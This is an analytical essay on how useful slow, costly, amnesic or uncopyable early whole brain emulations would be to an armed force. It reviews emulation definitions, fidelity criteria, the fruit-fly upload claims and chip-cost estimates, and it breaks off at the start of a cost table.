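# The military usefulness of early, imperfect and costly brain emulations

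## What is a brain emulation, and how could the first ones fall short?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular brain as software. Researchers would scan the brain in very fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model so that it behaves as the original brain would. Popular writing often calls this "mind uploading". Nobody has done it for a human, or convincingly for a worm or a fly, though models of the worm and the fly now exist that use the animals' real wiring.

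An emulation of a skilled person could be militarily useful because it would put that person's skill into a form that a state could own. The usual argument that emulations would give a state a great advantage assumes that they are fast, cheap, sane and easy to copy. In that argument, the first state with the technology scans its best weapons designers, codebreakers and strategists, makes thousands of copies, and runs them many times faster than a human brain. It gets decades of expert work done before its rivals can respond. The first emulations may lack all four qualities. An early emulation might think ten times more slowly than the person it came from, occupy a whole data centre, lose its memory, become delusional, or exist as a single installation that nobody can duplicate.

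### Emulation and simulation

The standard definition comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for the field that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. A simulation mimics a system's outward results. An emulation mimics the internal causes that produce those results, at some chosen level of detail. In the strict form of the definition, a brain has a state x that changes from moment to moment by a rule f, under inputs I, and gives outputs O by a second rule g:

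x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

The computer model has its own state X and rules F and G. It simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if F is also the same as the brain's rule f when each brain state is matched to a model state.

No model of a real brain is likely to pass the strict test for long. Brains are probably chaotic, so tiny initial differences between the brain and the model would grow until the two diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own random noise. Such a model would do things that the original might have done. An emulation of a general would show how that general tends to decide, but it would not predict a particular decision.

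*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) contrasts a brain emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The language model learns the patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An armed force could train a language model on an officer's papers today, and the model might do well on the kinds of questions the officer used to answer. The case for an emulation therefore depends on how well it would handle situations that the papers don't cover.

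Zanichelli and colleagues also list what a model needs to count as even a minimal emulation, including a complete and accurate wiring map, diverse cell types, connections that grow and disappear with experience, and the chemical signals that adjust whole circuits at once. For a "whole brain" they require at least 90% of the neurons. No existing model meets the full list. Meeting it would not show that a model is accurate, because they treat accuracy as a separate measurement.

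### From a dead brain to a running model

The scanning methods closest to practical use destroy the brain. Technicians first treat the tissue with chemicals that preserve its structure. They then cut it into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each one with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less, so the participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop thought a scan would need to resolve details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Even a tiny brain takes a lot of work at that scale. One team cut a male fruit fly's nervous system, which is the size of a poppy seed, into 66 pieces and ran seven electron microscopes for a year, according to a 2026 release from the British research funder UKRI (WebWire, *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*).

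A newer method may be quicker. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, describes how researchers can use a polymer to swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, then trace its connections with light microscopes. The method can also keep chemical labels on particular proteins, which electron microscopes reveal very little about.

The next step is tracing. Software lines up the images and follows each neuron from one section to the next, and people then correct its mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain involves about one exabyte of data (a billion gigabytes) and a human brain more than two thousand times that. Tracing produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

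A connectome leaves out how each neuron behaves. Modellers have to give every neuron an equation, which may be as simple as "add up the inputs and fire above a threshold" or may describe the flow of ions through the cell's membrane. Each equation has adjustable numbers, such as the strength of a connection or the time a neuron needs to recover after firing. According to Schons, even one digital neuron with a few connections has hundreds of these numbers, and detailed versions often have millions. Ideally, modellers would set them by recording the same neurons in the living brain. Nobody can record every neuron in a mammal, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that to stay true for the foreseeable future. Modellers would instead have to infer behaviour from structure, using relationships learned in small animals, which is still an unsolved problem.

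The model also needs update rules, which specify how connections change over time. Learning and lasting memory depend on them. Without working update rules, the result would be a frozen emulation, which could respond to a question but could not learn from the answer or remember the conversation the next day.

Finally, programmers must connect the model to a robot or to a simulated body in simulated surroundings. They convert events in and around the body into signals in the right sensory neurons. Activity in the motor neurons then moves the body, which changes the next sensory signals. Programmers must also supply the hormones and other signals that a brain normally receives from its body.

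Builders could in principle do all this without understanding how a brain produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom adopt as a central hypothesis that a full database of the brain's parts, plus the local rules by which they change, should be enough. This makes the project look more feasible, but it also means that a team could switch on a malfunctioning mind and have little idea how to repair it.

### Four defects

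Speed is simulated time divided by clock time, so an emulation at speed 1 runs as fast as a human. At 0.1, it would need ten months for a study that would take the original person one. The usual argument for military advantage depends on emulations outpacing rivals, and a slow emulation is useless where it must keep up with the enemy. The first emulations are likely to be slow. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that they may have to model the brain in finer detail than later ones, because nobody will yet know which details are safe to leave out. Human-scale simulations have so far run far slower than real time, even with heavily simplified neurons.

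The extra detail also costs money. Schons expects that a human-scale model would probably need all the computing power of a large data centre. If so, a military could run only a handful of copies, not the thousands that the usual argument assumes, and the money for each could instead pay for aircraft, engineers or other AI systems. Slowness adds to the cost, because an emulation running at a tenth of human speed occupies the machine for ten hours to do an hour of thinking.

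An emulation might also be mentally impaired or unstable. Damaged tissue, tracing errors, missing hormones or slightly wrong update rules could each cause something like amnesia, seizures or psychosis, and an emulation that seems normal for an hour might deteriorate over a week. Military work depends on trustworthy judgement, so an emulation would be much less useful if officers had to check everything it produced. Copying makes this worse, because every copy inherits the fault.

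Computers normally copy files perfectly, but copying an emulation could be unreliable. A running emulation may be spread across thousands of processors whose contents change constantly, and a copy that records them at slightly different moments may not run. Special hardware might also hold part of the emulation's state in a physical form that nobody can read out. Nobody knows how likely these problems are, but the usual argument that emulations would matter depends heavily on copying. Sandberg and Bostrom do not discuss war, but the economic reason they give for studying emulation is that "copyable brains" could have an immense impact. Without copying, a state that scans one brilliant engineer gets only one more engineer, with no backup if the machine fails or an enemy destroys the building.

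### Ability, value and power

Suppose a navy owns an emulation of a veteran sonar analyst. Tests on the emulation could settle whether it can pick out a submarine in a recording at all. Whether it does the job better than human analysts or ordinary software would for the same money depends on prices and on how good the alternatives have become. Whether other navies must now move their submarines, build quieter ones or start their own emulation programmes depends on what those navies know and how they can respond.

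Accuracy, value for money, strategic importance and decisive advantage are easy to confuse. An emulation might identify submarines perfectly and still be a waste of money. Even if it is worth its price, it might not change the balance of power at sea. It becomes a strategic asset only if it changes what the state can do, or what rivals must plan for, more than spending the same money on something else would. To give the state a decisive strategic advantage, it would have to create a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, which is a much higher bar.

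### The state of the science in late 2026

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers published its wiring in 1986. They have since mapped about ten individual worms, and models linked to simulated bodies reproduce some basic behaviours. No one has yet built a faithful emulation, largely because there is too little data on what the neurons do. Schons reports that the best recordings capture about half of the neurons in a worm held still and less than a third in one that moves freely.

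Progress has been fastest in fruit flies. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium completed a map of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections. A map of a male fly followed in September 2026, with 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections. It joins the brain to the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, and Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as fully proofread. Another team mapped a female's brain and nerve cord and traced which muscles and organs the neurons serve. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that the strongest connections to a body part usually come from sensors in the same part, while the central brain has only weak influence. The team estimated influence by simulating signals passing through the map, but biologists have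 found cases in flies and worms where the wiring and the measured activity disagree.

The boldest claim came on March 8, 2026, when Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco startup Eon Systems, published *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). He credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy", and a video showed it walking, grooming and feeding in a virtual world.

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Eon's engineers joined an existing model of the fly's brain, with about 140,000 very simple neurons, to an existing simulated body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensations to the brain model, reads the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body, and turns it into instructions such as "go forward" or "turn". The engineers chose some of these translations by hand. Controllers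 already trained to imitate real flies then move the legs. Eon also acknowledges that plasticity and learning are "largely missing", along with hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger. The virtual fly therefore cannot form lasting memories, and neither could a human emulation with the same gap.

Critics objected that the simulated body, rather than the brain model, produced most of the behaviour. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn commands into leg movements, and Eon's model contains none of them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) replaced the brain model. Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington demonstrated the problem by connecting a simulated worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body and training a network to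 translate between the two, which got the fly to walk. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used the same kind of training, deep reinforcement learning, whereas Eon's own account describes hand-chosen links and imitation. On either account, lifelike movement is poor evidence that the brain model is right.

Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of Zanichelli and colleagues' report, told The Transmitter it was fair to say the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly". Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* calls for agreed definitions and success criteria before anyone claims an upload. Governments also have a reason to want these, because an intelligence service judging a rival's supposed emulation from a video would be worse placed than Eon's critics, who at least had a technical account to read.

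No complete wiring map exists for the mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. In September 2025 the largest densely mapped piece was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons. Schons believes new methods could produce the whole map in about five years for $100 million, compared with a 2023 estimate of billions of dollars and up to 17 years. The largest human sample at this resolution is also about a cubic millimetre, and people had fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

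Stanford researchers began a different kind of project in November 2026. They plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 living people over five years and train an AI model on it, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The scanners locate activity to about a millimetre, and a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains thousands of neurons. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) hypothesises that a model fitted to enough of this data, together with records of behaviour, could rival the detail of recordings made inside the brain. Even if that works, the model would predict a brain's responses without a map of the connections that cause them. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, it would be a simulation, though one trained on much richer data than a diary.

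## How faithful must an emulation be before an armed force could use it?

A navy that wanted an emulated sonar analyst would need to know whether the model could do the work. The model's level of detail, such as whether it tracked every protein in the brain or only the firing of neurons, would matter to the people building and paying for it. Sandberg and Bostrom use separate scales for the two. Their success criteria, numbered 1a to 6c, describe what a model achieves, and their levels of detail, numbered 1 to 11, describe how finely it represents the brain.

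The scales are easy to confuse, because more detail sounds like more success. In 2024, for example, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a simulation that, according to Schons, included as many neurons as a human brain, about 86 billion. But they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells, and they gave each neuron about 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. They had modelled individual neurons without the accurate record of a brain's parts that criterion 2 requires. Conversely, a fairly coarse model might do a job well if the missing detail turned out not to matter.

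### How finely to model the brain

| Level of detail | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing in modules, as in classic AI programs |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Populations of neurons, with their activity averaged over time |
| 4 | The firing of neurons and the changing state of their connections |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in separate compartments of each neuron |
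| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolic chemicals |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity |
| 8 | How proteins join into larger complexes |
| 9 | Where those complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | The behaviour of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

From level 4 onwards, each level keeps everything in the one before and adds to it. Models at the top of the table need a lot of theory, because the modeller has to know what each brain region computes. Models at the bottom need less theory but enormous amounts of data and computing power.

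At the 2007 Oxford workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled participants on which level a human emulation would need. Most answers fell between levels 4 and 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought that the first emulations might need elements from level 8 or 9, though mature ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. The neuroscientist John Fiala thought that level 4 was the lowest level that could capture what is specific to one person's brain, and that a full account of the brain's computation would probably need level 6 or finer.

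The poll is weak evidence. The roadmap thanks only thirteen participants by name, among them an economist and several philosophers, and everyone there had chosen to spend two days on brain emulation. A much larger survey, *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), asked 312 neuroscientists the narrower question of how the brain stores long-term memories. About 70% agreed that memories are stored mainly in which neurons connect and how strongly, which fits a model at around level 4 or 5. But there was no consensus on which physical features or scales are critical, so the survey doesn't establish what a builder would need to measure.

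Zanichelli and colleagues set their requirements for a minimal emulation by grading models on seven dimensions. The table gives the two ends of their scale.

| Dimension | Pure simulation | "Minimal brain emulation" |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Random or artificial | Complete connectome with verified connections |
| Coverage | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body |
| Cell types | One | Many, possibly including cells other than neurons |
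| Plasticity | None | Full, including growth and loss of connections |
| Neuron model | No realistic neurons | Neurons divided into compartments |
| Neuromodulation (chemical signals that adjust whole circuits) | None | Several interacting systems with feedback |
| Time | None, or only "before" and "after" | Steps of microseconds or less |

This standard requires dividing neurons into compartments, which puts a model at level 5. A level 4 model, which treats each neuron as a single point, would miss the standard even though the workshop's range included level 4. This matters to scientists because the standard exists to stop people from calling every brain-like program an emulation, but a navy could use a model that failed it if the model found submarines.

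### What each success criterion would be worth

| Success criterion | What the model achieves | What an armed force could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components and their interactions | Research |
| 1b Complete scan | A detailed 3D image of one brain | Research |
| 2 Brain database | A record that links each object in the scan to its properties | Research; nothing runs yet |
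| 3 Functional brain emulation | Basic brain activity, such as deep sleep or waking | Perhaps test drugs or study injuries |
| 4 Species-generic emulation | The full range of normal human behaviour and learning | Train it like a recruit |
| 5 Individual emulation | One person's characteristic activity, with most memories and skills | Draw on an expert's existing knowledge |
| 6a Social role-fit emulation | All the tasks of some human job, to the satisfaction of the people around it | Give it the job |
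| 6b Mind emulation | Conscious experience like the original's | Nothing extra |
| 6c Personal identity emulation | Survival of the original person | Nothing extra, but volunteers may be easier to find |

A brain database would be a very large file that scientists could search for circuits worth imitating. The spin-offs might be valuable, but the database couldn't answer a question. Criterion 3 requires a model that runs and produces the kinds of activity a brain produces, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. Such a model could still be unable to hold a conversation. Even this stage is hard to reach. Schons notes that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, modelling feeding in a fruit fly's brain, kept most of the virtual brain silent to prevent interference.

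Useful work becomes a realistic prospect at criterion 4, because a generic emulation could learn a trade. An individual emulation, which meets criterion 5, would already be trained. However, scanning a preserved brain records its structure but not its activity, so Sandberg and Bostrom expect the emulation to have forgotten the period just before the scan. Older memories should survive better. *Structural brain preservation* cites surgery in which doctors cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, after which the patient wakes with memory and personality largely intact. Even if a scanned weapons designer forgot the idea she had that morning, she would probably remember her thirty years of physics.

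Criterion 5 still measures likeness, not competence. An emulation meets it if its activity resembles the original brain's more than any other brain's and it keeps most of the person's memories and skills. It might have the designer's temper, her jokes and most of what she knew but be unable to follow a long calculation, which would make it a waste of money for an armed force that had paid for her calculations.

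Criterion 6a is the relevant one for work because it refers to work directly. It also requires that the emulation be accepted in its role. An emulated analyst would fail if no captain would act on its reports, however accurate they were. Few jobs need anything like the hardest version of this requirement, a personalised Turing test in which people who knew the original cannot tell its answers from the emulation's.

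### Consciousness and identity

Two emulations that give the same outputs in every situation are equally good at breaking codes, whether or not either is conscious. Consciousness may matter a great deal to what a state can rightly do to an emulation, but a navy that has confirmed 6a doesn't need to settle 6b to know what work the emulation will do.

In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) disputes the assumption that ability can be separated from feeling so easily. He considers an emulation made from a wiring diagram alone. Being motivated seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation without feelings may have no motives. It may also have no beliefs, because on many theories a state only counts as a belief if it combines with desires to produce action. Its owners would then have a giant calculator that they could neither understand nor persuade to do anything.

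This is a good reason to doubt that an emulation without consciousness would pass 6a, but it does not give a navy a reason to test for consciousness separately. If missing feelings left an emulated analyst with no interest in sonar, the navy would notice right away because the analyst would produce no reports. An analyst that kept producing good reports would have whatever motivation the work requires, in some form.

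Identity matters earlier, when a state recruits people to be scanned. Because the scan would kill her, a healthy expert who volunteers has to trust that the emulation will be a continuation of herself. If she thinks it will only be a good copy, volunteering means dying for the programme. Mandelbaum argues that wiring alone would leave out much of what people consider part of themselves, such as being calm or energetic. If the best candidates doubted that they would continue as emulations, the state might have to rely on people who were already dying, or on the preserved brains of people who had agreed in advance. These might not be the experts it most wanted, and they might not be at their best when scanned.

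### Could a narrow job need less?

Criterion 4 requires the full range of human behaviour, which no job requires. A sonar analyst doesn't have to walk or smell smoke, and the navy has no use for most of the analyst's memories. So an emulation might meet 6a, the role criterion, for one job while falling well short of 4 and 5. Sandberg and Bostrom allow for this when they say it is not obvious how the role criterion relates to the others. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarises Nick Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* as also allowing that a low-fidelity copy might be humanlike only in doing some human tasks, and alien in other ways.

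It is hard to know which shortfalls are harmless. Suppose an emulated analyst passes every test on recordings of submarines but has lost the ordinary human sense that something is odd. Its users may not notice the loss until an enemy behaves unusually. The builders can't easily rule this out by inspecting the emulation, since they may not know how it produces the analyst's skill.

Zanichelli and colleagues make the problem more precise with two scales of observable behaviour. The first is the learning horizon, which runs from no learning to learning that lasts for seconds, days or years. The second ranks models by the situations they can handle. A model at the lowest level produces no behaviour. At the next level it handles some situations of the kind used to build and test it, then all of them, and at the highest level it also handles situations outside that range.

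To sort one clean recording, an emulated analyst might have to learn over only a few seconds and handle only familiar sounds. To keep watch throughout a patrol, it would also have to remember on Thursday what the sea sounded like on Monday. War also makes unfamiliar sounds more likely, since an enemy who learns which sounds the analyst recognises has every reason to change them. An emulation that was adequate in peacetime trials could therefore become inadequate within weeks, even if it developed no fault.

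An emulation could therefore do a narrow task much more easily than a narrow job. Criterion 6a covers all the tasks of the role, including taking corrections, noticing that the equipment has changed and knowing when to wake the captain. A navy could avoid some of these demands by having human analysts keep the watch and send the emulation only the recordings that suited it, but it would then be paying for an emulation that did only part of an analyst's job.

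An emulation used for desk work would not need an emulated spinal cord. The spinal cord helps control the body and learns from experience, so an emulated brain with a substitute cord might need months of subjective time to regain control of its limbs. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that its simulated body would be essentially paralysed until then. This would hinder a codebreaker less than a pilot, if the codebreaker could see text and answer without using its limbs.

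### A codebreaker with and without learning

Suppose a navy has an individual emulation of an experienced codebreaker, running at human speed, and the enemy has just introduced a new cipher.

If its update rules work, the emulation starts with the original's skill and improves. In the first days it notices that one station always sends its weather report at dawn, so it can guess the opening words. By the second week it can recognise a careless operator from small habits. In the third week it returns to a method that failed in the first, because a new batch of messages has removed the obstacle. Within a month or two it may know this cipher better than anyone on its own side. On the 2025 scales, it can learn over weeks at least and cope with a problem unlike those it was tested on.

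An emulation without the update rules would have the same education and old memories, because those are already in its connections. It may even be able to follow an argument for a while. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that working memory may depend on self-sustaining patterns of activity, and some short-lived effects of experience on temporary chemical changes. Neither needs lasting changes in the connections. But they describe the probable result of leaving out the update rules as a "severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia", which is the inability to form new memories.

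Notes would help up to a point. Suppose, for illustration, that the frozen codebreaker can work on a problem for 20 minutes before losing the thread. If a summary of the work so far takes 5 minutes to read, 15 minutes remain for new work. The summary grows as the work continues, and once it takes 20 minutes to read, no time is left for anything new. Staff could shorten it, but then a person or another program would have to decide what mattered, which is a large part of codebreaking. A summary also can't easily convey the feel for a careless operator that the learning version picked up in its second week.

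The frozen version could still do tasks that fit into one sitting, such as judging whether a garbled decryption reads like a real naval message or picking the most promising of ten intercepts. If the system allowed it, staff could restart the emulation for each task from a snapshot, a stored copy of its full state. Its amnesia would then do no harm, and it would start every task equally fresh.

Versions between these two are possible because the brain changes at several speeds. Connections adjust to repeated firing within a fraction of a second, and most brain models can include this with little extra computation. Lasting changes in strength take minutes to hours. The small spines that carry many connections can appear or disappear over hours or days, and new neurons take more than a week to have an effect. Sandberg and Bostrom think that builders could probably ignore new neurons if an emulation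 only had to work faithfully for a few days. A navy might accept that limit and restart the codebreaker every few days with a summary of what it had learned. This would be much better than having it lose track of its work every 20 minutes, provided that the rules for the faster changes were correct. Wrong rules could do damage that leaving them out would not.

### The first human emulations may be nobody in particular

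Schons expects the first emulations to be generic. Builders will almost certainly have to pool data from many brains to get enough coverage, so the result will have the general workings of a human mind but not any one person's memories and personality. He regards faithfully transferring a whole person as a further, more speculative step.

If he is right, much of the usual military argument disappears, at least for a time. A state could not turn its best weapons designer into software, preserve the knowledge of an expert who was about to retire or die, or scan a captured enemy officer to question the copy. Testers would also lose a way of checking the result, because a generic emulation has no original whose past decisions they could compare with its own, no colleagues who could say whether it sounds right, and no record of loyalty.

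A generic emulation could still learn, but the state would have to pay to train it. If a human recruit needs four years to become a competent analyst, a generic emulation with the same aptitude would need four years at human speed and forty at a tenth of that speed. It might also start with less knowledge than a recruit. Any human brain can learn a language, but knowing Russian or English is a memory, and it isn't clear how much of such knowledge would survive averaging many brains. If the trained emulation could be copied, the state would have to pay for the training only once. A generic emulation that was both frozen and untrained would have almost no military use, because it could never acquire the skills it lacked.

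An emulation might be partly generic and partly individual. Builders could take the whole wiring diagram from one dead expert and use pooled data only for the behaviour of each type of neuron. If most neuroscientists in the 2025 survey are right about where memories are stored, copying the wiring could also copy some of the expert's knowledge. It is unknown whether that knowledge would be usable, because the survey also found no agreement on which details matter.

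### Is there a level that works?

All of this assumes that some level of detail above single atoms is good enough. Sandberg and Bostrom call this condition scale separation, meaning that a system's large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on the details at smaller scales. Engineers can use a computer's logic operations to predict what it will calculate, without tracking the electric currents underneath. Turbulent fluids lack this separation, so predicting their large-scale motion requires modelling the small eddies too. If brains were like that, an emulation would have to include all the smaller scales and would probably be impossible to build.

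In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, the physicist Richard Jones argues that brains have no convenient level at which to emulate them. Computers have clean layers because people designed them that way, he says, but brains evolved, and the basic unit of information processing in biology is the molecule. The economist Robin Hanson replies in *Reply to Jones on Ems* that researchers have already emulated some of the brain's input and output systems while ignoring molecules, and that randomness in molecular events is easy to imitate. Hanson's examples show that parts of the nervous system can be usefully emulated without molecular detail, but they are weaker evidence about memory and judgement, which a codebreaker needs most.

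Mandelbaum adds that even in the roundworm *C. elegans*, neuromodulators act on every neuron and connection, and can switch an entire circuit on or off. Drugs can put people to sleep or make them hallucinate, probably without changing the wiring. This is a strong case against relying on a wiring diagram alone, but a much weaker one against levels 5 and 6, which include the state of these chemical systems. Mandelbaum accepts that such chemistry might be modelled, but warns that if this requires modelling individual molecules, the project becomes unfeasible for the foreseeable future.

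*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a newer version of the objection, in which Milinkovic and Aru argue that brain processes, from ion channels to waves across the whole brain, are so closely coupled that a change at one scale alters the entire computation. Their subject is consciousness, but if the claim is true of thinking in general, it also casts doubt on an emulation's abilities. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) addresses a related worry that, because of chaos, rounding errors would make a digital model diverge from the brain. It replies that brain activity tends to settle into patterns called attractors, which limit the paths it can take, so a model might miss the exact path and still capture what matters.

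Sandberg and Bostrom concede that small events can have large effects, since stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision. But they argue that an emulation only has to reproduce the functions that matter, not every detail. They cite an encouraging result in which a simple two-variable equation reproduced 21 kinds of neural firing behaviour, while a standard model of ion currents reproduced 19 and needed about ninety times as much arithmetic. However, that comparison left out the neuron's branches, which can do computations of their own.

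They treat scale separation as an assumption to test, by modelling small neural systems at different levels and comparing each model with the real tissue. For a fuller test, experimenters could train an insect, scan it, and see whether the emulation still shows the trained response. If it does, a scan at that level can preserve a skill. Experimenters could then try to teach the emulation something new, which would show whether the update rules work well enough to add a skill. They can't yet run this second test on the Berkeley fly model or Eon's, because neither can learn.

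## What would an hour of an emulation's work cost?

An emulation's level of detail affects its price as well as its abilities, because finer models need more computer chips. If an armed force rents the chips, an hour on the clock costs the number of chips times the hourly rent for each. During that hour, an emulation running at speed s gets through s hours of its own time. Only a fraction of that time, u, yields work good enough to accept, because the emulation has to sleep and rest, and its owners will reject some of what it produces. So:

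cost of an accepted hour = (number of chips × price per chip-hour) / (s × u)

The number of chips needed is much less certain than the price of a chip, which is easy to look up. Estimates for emulating a human brain at human speed imply anything from 10,000 to 150 billion chips.

### Chips needed at each level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the processing needed at each level by multiplying the number of parts in the model by the operations needed to update each part and the updates per second. They estimated memory from the number of values the computer has to hold. The table converts their figures into Nvidia H100 chips, which can each perform about 67 trillion suitable operations a second and hold 80 gigabytes in fast memory.

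| Level of detail | Operations per second | H100s to do the arithmetic | Memory (petabytes) | H100s to hold the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (firing of neurons) | 10^18 | 15,000 | 8 | 100,000 |
| 5 (currents in compartments) | 10^22 | 150 million | 10 | 125,000 |
| 6 (chemical concentrations) | 10^25 | 150 billion | 1,000 | 12.5 million |

Sandberg and Bostrom stress that these estimates are rough. The inputs they list for level 4 (10^15 connections, ten operations each, 1,000 updates a second) multiply to 10^19 operations a second, which would require 150,000 chips for the arithmetic instead of 15,000.

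Most participants in the 2007 workshop favoured levels 4 to 6, which vary enormously in cost. Level 4 would fill a very large data centre. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, uses a forecast of about 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2026. Level 5 would need almost four times that many, and level 6 almost 4,000 times.

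A state could use fewer chips by running the model more slowly. About 125,000 chips could hold the level 5 model, but they would take 50 days to simulate an hour. The hour would be no cheaper, because the chips would still have to do the same amount of arithmetic.

### Why newer estimates are lower

Zanichelli and colleagues worked out the requirements for two simplified models. In the more complex one, each neuron has five compartments, and connections briefly strengthen or weaken with use. djbinder used the data published with their report to estimate that this model needs 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second, which would take about 209,000 chips. Sandberg and Bostrom's processing figure for level 5 is roughly 700 times higher, although both models describe electrical activity inside neurons divided into compartments.

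The main reason is the number of compartments. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^15 compartments for 10^11 neurons, or 10,000 per neuron, which is about one for every connection. The 2025 model has five per neuron and about 2,300 times fewer in total, and it does about 15 times less arithmetic for each. Together, these differences mean that simulating its neurons takes about 34,000 times less arithmetic. The overall gap is smaller because the 2025 model counts connections separately, and they account for 98% of its processing.

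Nobody knows which number is closer to what an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments may often be enough to capture how a neuron's branches interact with its body, but that highly detailed models could need hundreds.

djbinder then adjusts the 2025 figure in several steps:

- Adding the update rules for lasting memory, which the 2025 model leaves out, doubles the processing and raises the memory from 2.7 to about 5 petabytes.
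- Updating a connection only when a signal arrives cuts the processing about 25-fold. The 2025 model updates every connection 10,000 times a second, but a typical neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second, so nearly all of those updates change nothing.
- Storing many of the numbers less precisely doubles the speed of the arithmetic and reduces the memory to about 3.5 petabytes.
- Deleting the weakest connections reduces the memory to about 2 petabytes, or 1 in the most optimistic case.

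After these changes, about 5,000 chips could do the arithmetic, but holding the model takes many more. djbinder's central estimate is 20,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to 40,000.

### How reliable is the figure of 20,000 chips?

djbinder wrote the post with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed hardware calculation. Much of it agrees with the hardware chapter of Zanichelli and colleagues' report. Their models do leave out long-term learning, and they also consider memory and the links between chips a tighter limit than arithmetic.

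Zanichelli and colleagues compare their human model with Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s built by xAI, which could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second. That speed depends on circuits designed for the dense blocks of arithmetic in AI models. According to djbinder, whose post corrects the report on this point, brain simulations can't use these circuits because their calculations are too scattered. Without the circuits, Colossus would manage about 6.7 × 10^18 operations a second, roughly half of what the model needs before any savings.

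The two sources also differ on how much processing a computer would save by updating connections only when signals arrive. Zanichelli and colleagues expect savings of several orders of magnitude, even if the computer still updates every neuron at every step. But if neurons account for 2% of the original processing, as djbinder calculates, the total can't fall more than about 50-fold. The 25-fold saving in djbinder's post is therefore more cautious, though it could still be too high. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that tracking so many signals could cancel the benefit in large, densely connected networks, which include the human brain.

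The least supported step is deleting connections. djbinder considers removing the weakest 50–90% but acknowledges that nobody has validated this for realistic brain simulations. If connections store memories, as most neuroscientists in the 2025 survey thought, deleting them might remove some of the expertise the state was paying for. An emulation that kept all its connections would need about 44,000 chips.

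Simulating each neuron with 500 compartments instead of five would take far more chips, about 230,000 for the neurons' arithmetic alone, even at the lower precision that djbinder assumes. Updating connections less often would barely reduce the total, because nearly all the arithmetic would be inside the neurons.

Schons also gives 20,000 chips for a human brain, but this isn't independent support. He led the 2025 report, and his figure is for the simplest possible neurons. djbinder reaches the same figure by starting with more complex neurons and then reducing the number of chips needed. Neither calculation includes neuromodulation, so the model each describes would fail the 2025 standard for a minimal emulation. The estimate of 20,000 chips is a reasonable but optimistic starting point.

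### The price of an accepted hour

Suppose an emulation runs at human speed and works 8 hours a day, and its owners accept everything it produces. The usable fraction is then one third. At $2 per chip-hour, the price djbinder uses, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour to run, so each accepted hour costs $120,000. A year of continuous running costs about $350 million and yields 2,920 accepted hours, about as many as one and a half full-time employees work.

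Two dollars an hour is now too low for an H100. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents rose 40% as demand for AI soared. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put an index of completed rentals at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026 and the median advertised price at $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported an implied rent of $2.95 by November 28. At that price, an accepted hour costs $177,000.

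The table shows how the cost changes under other assumptions, with the usable fraction kept at one third.

| Case | Chips | Speed | Rent per year | Cost of an accepted hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
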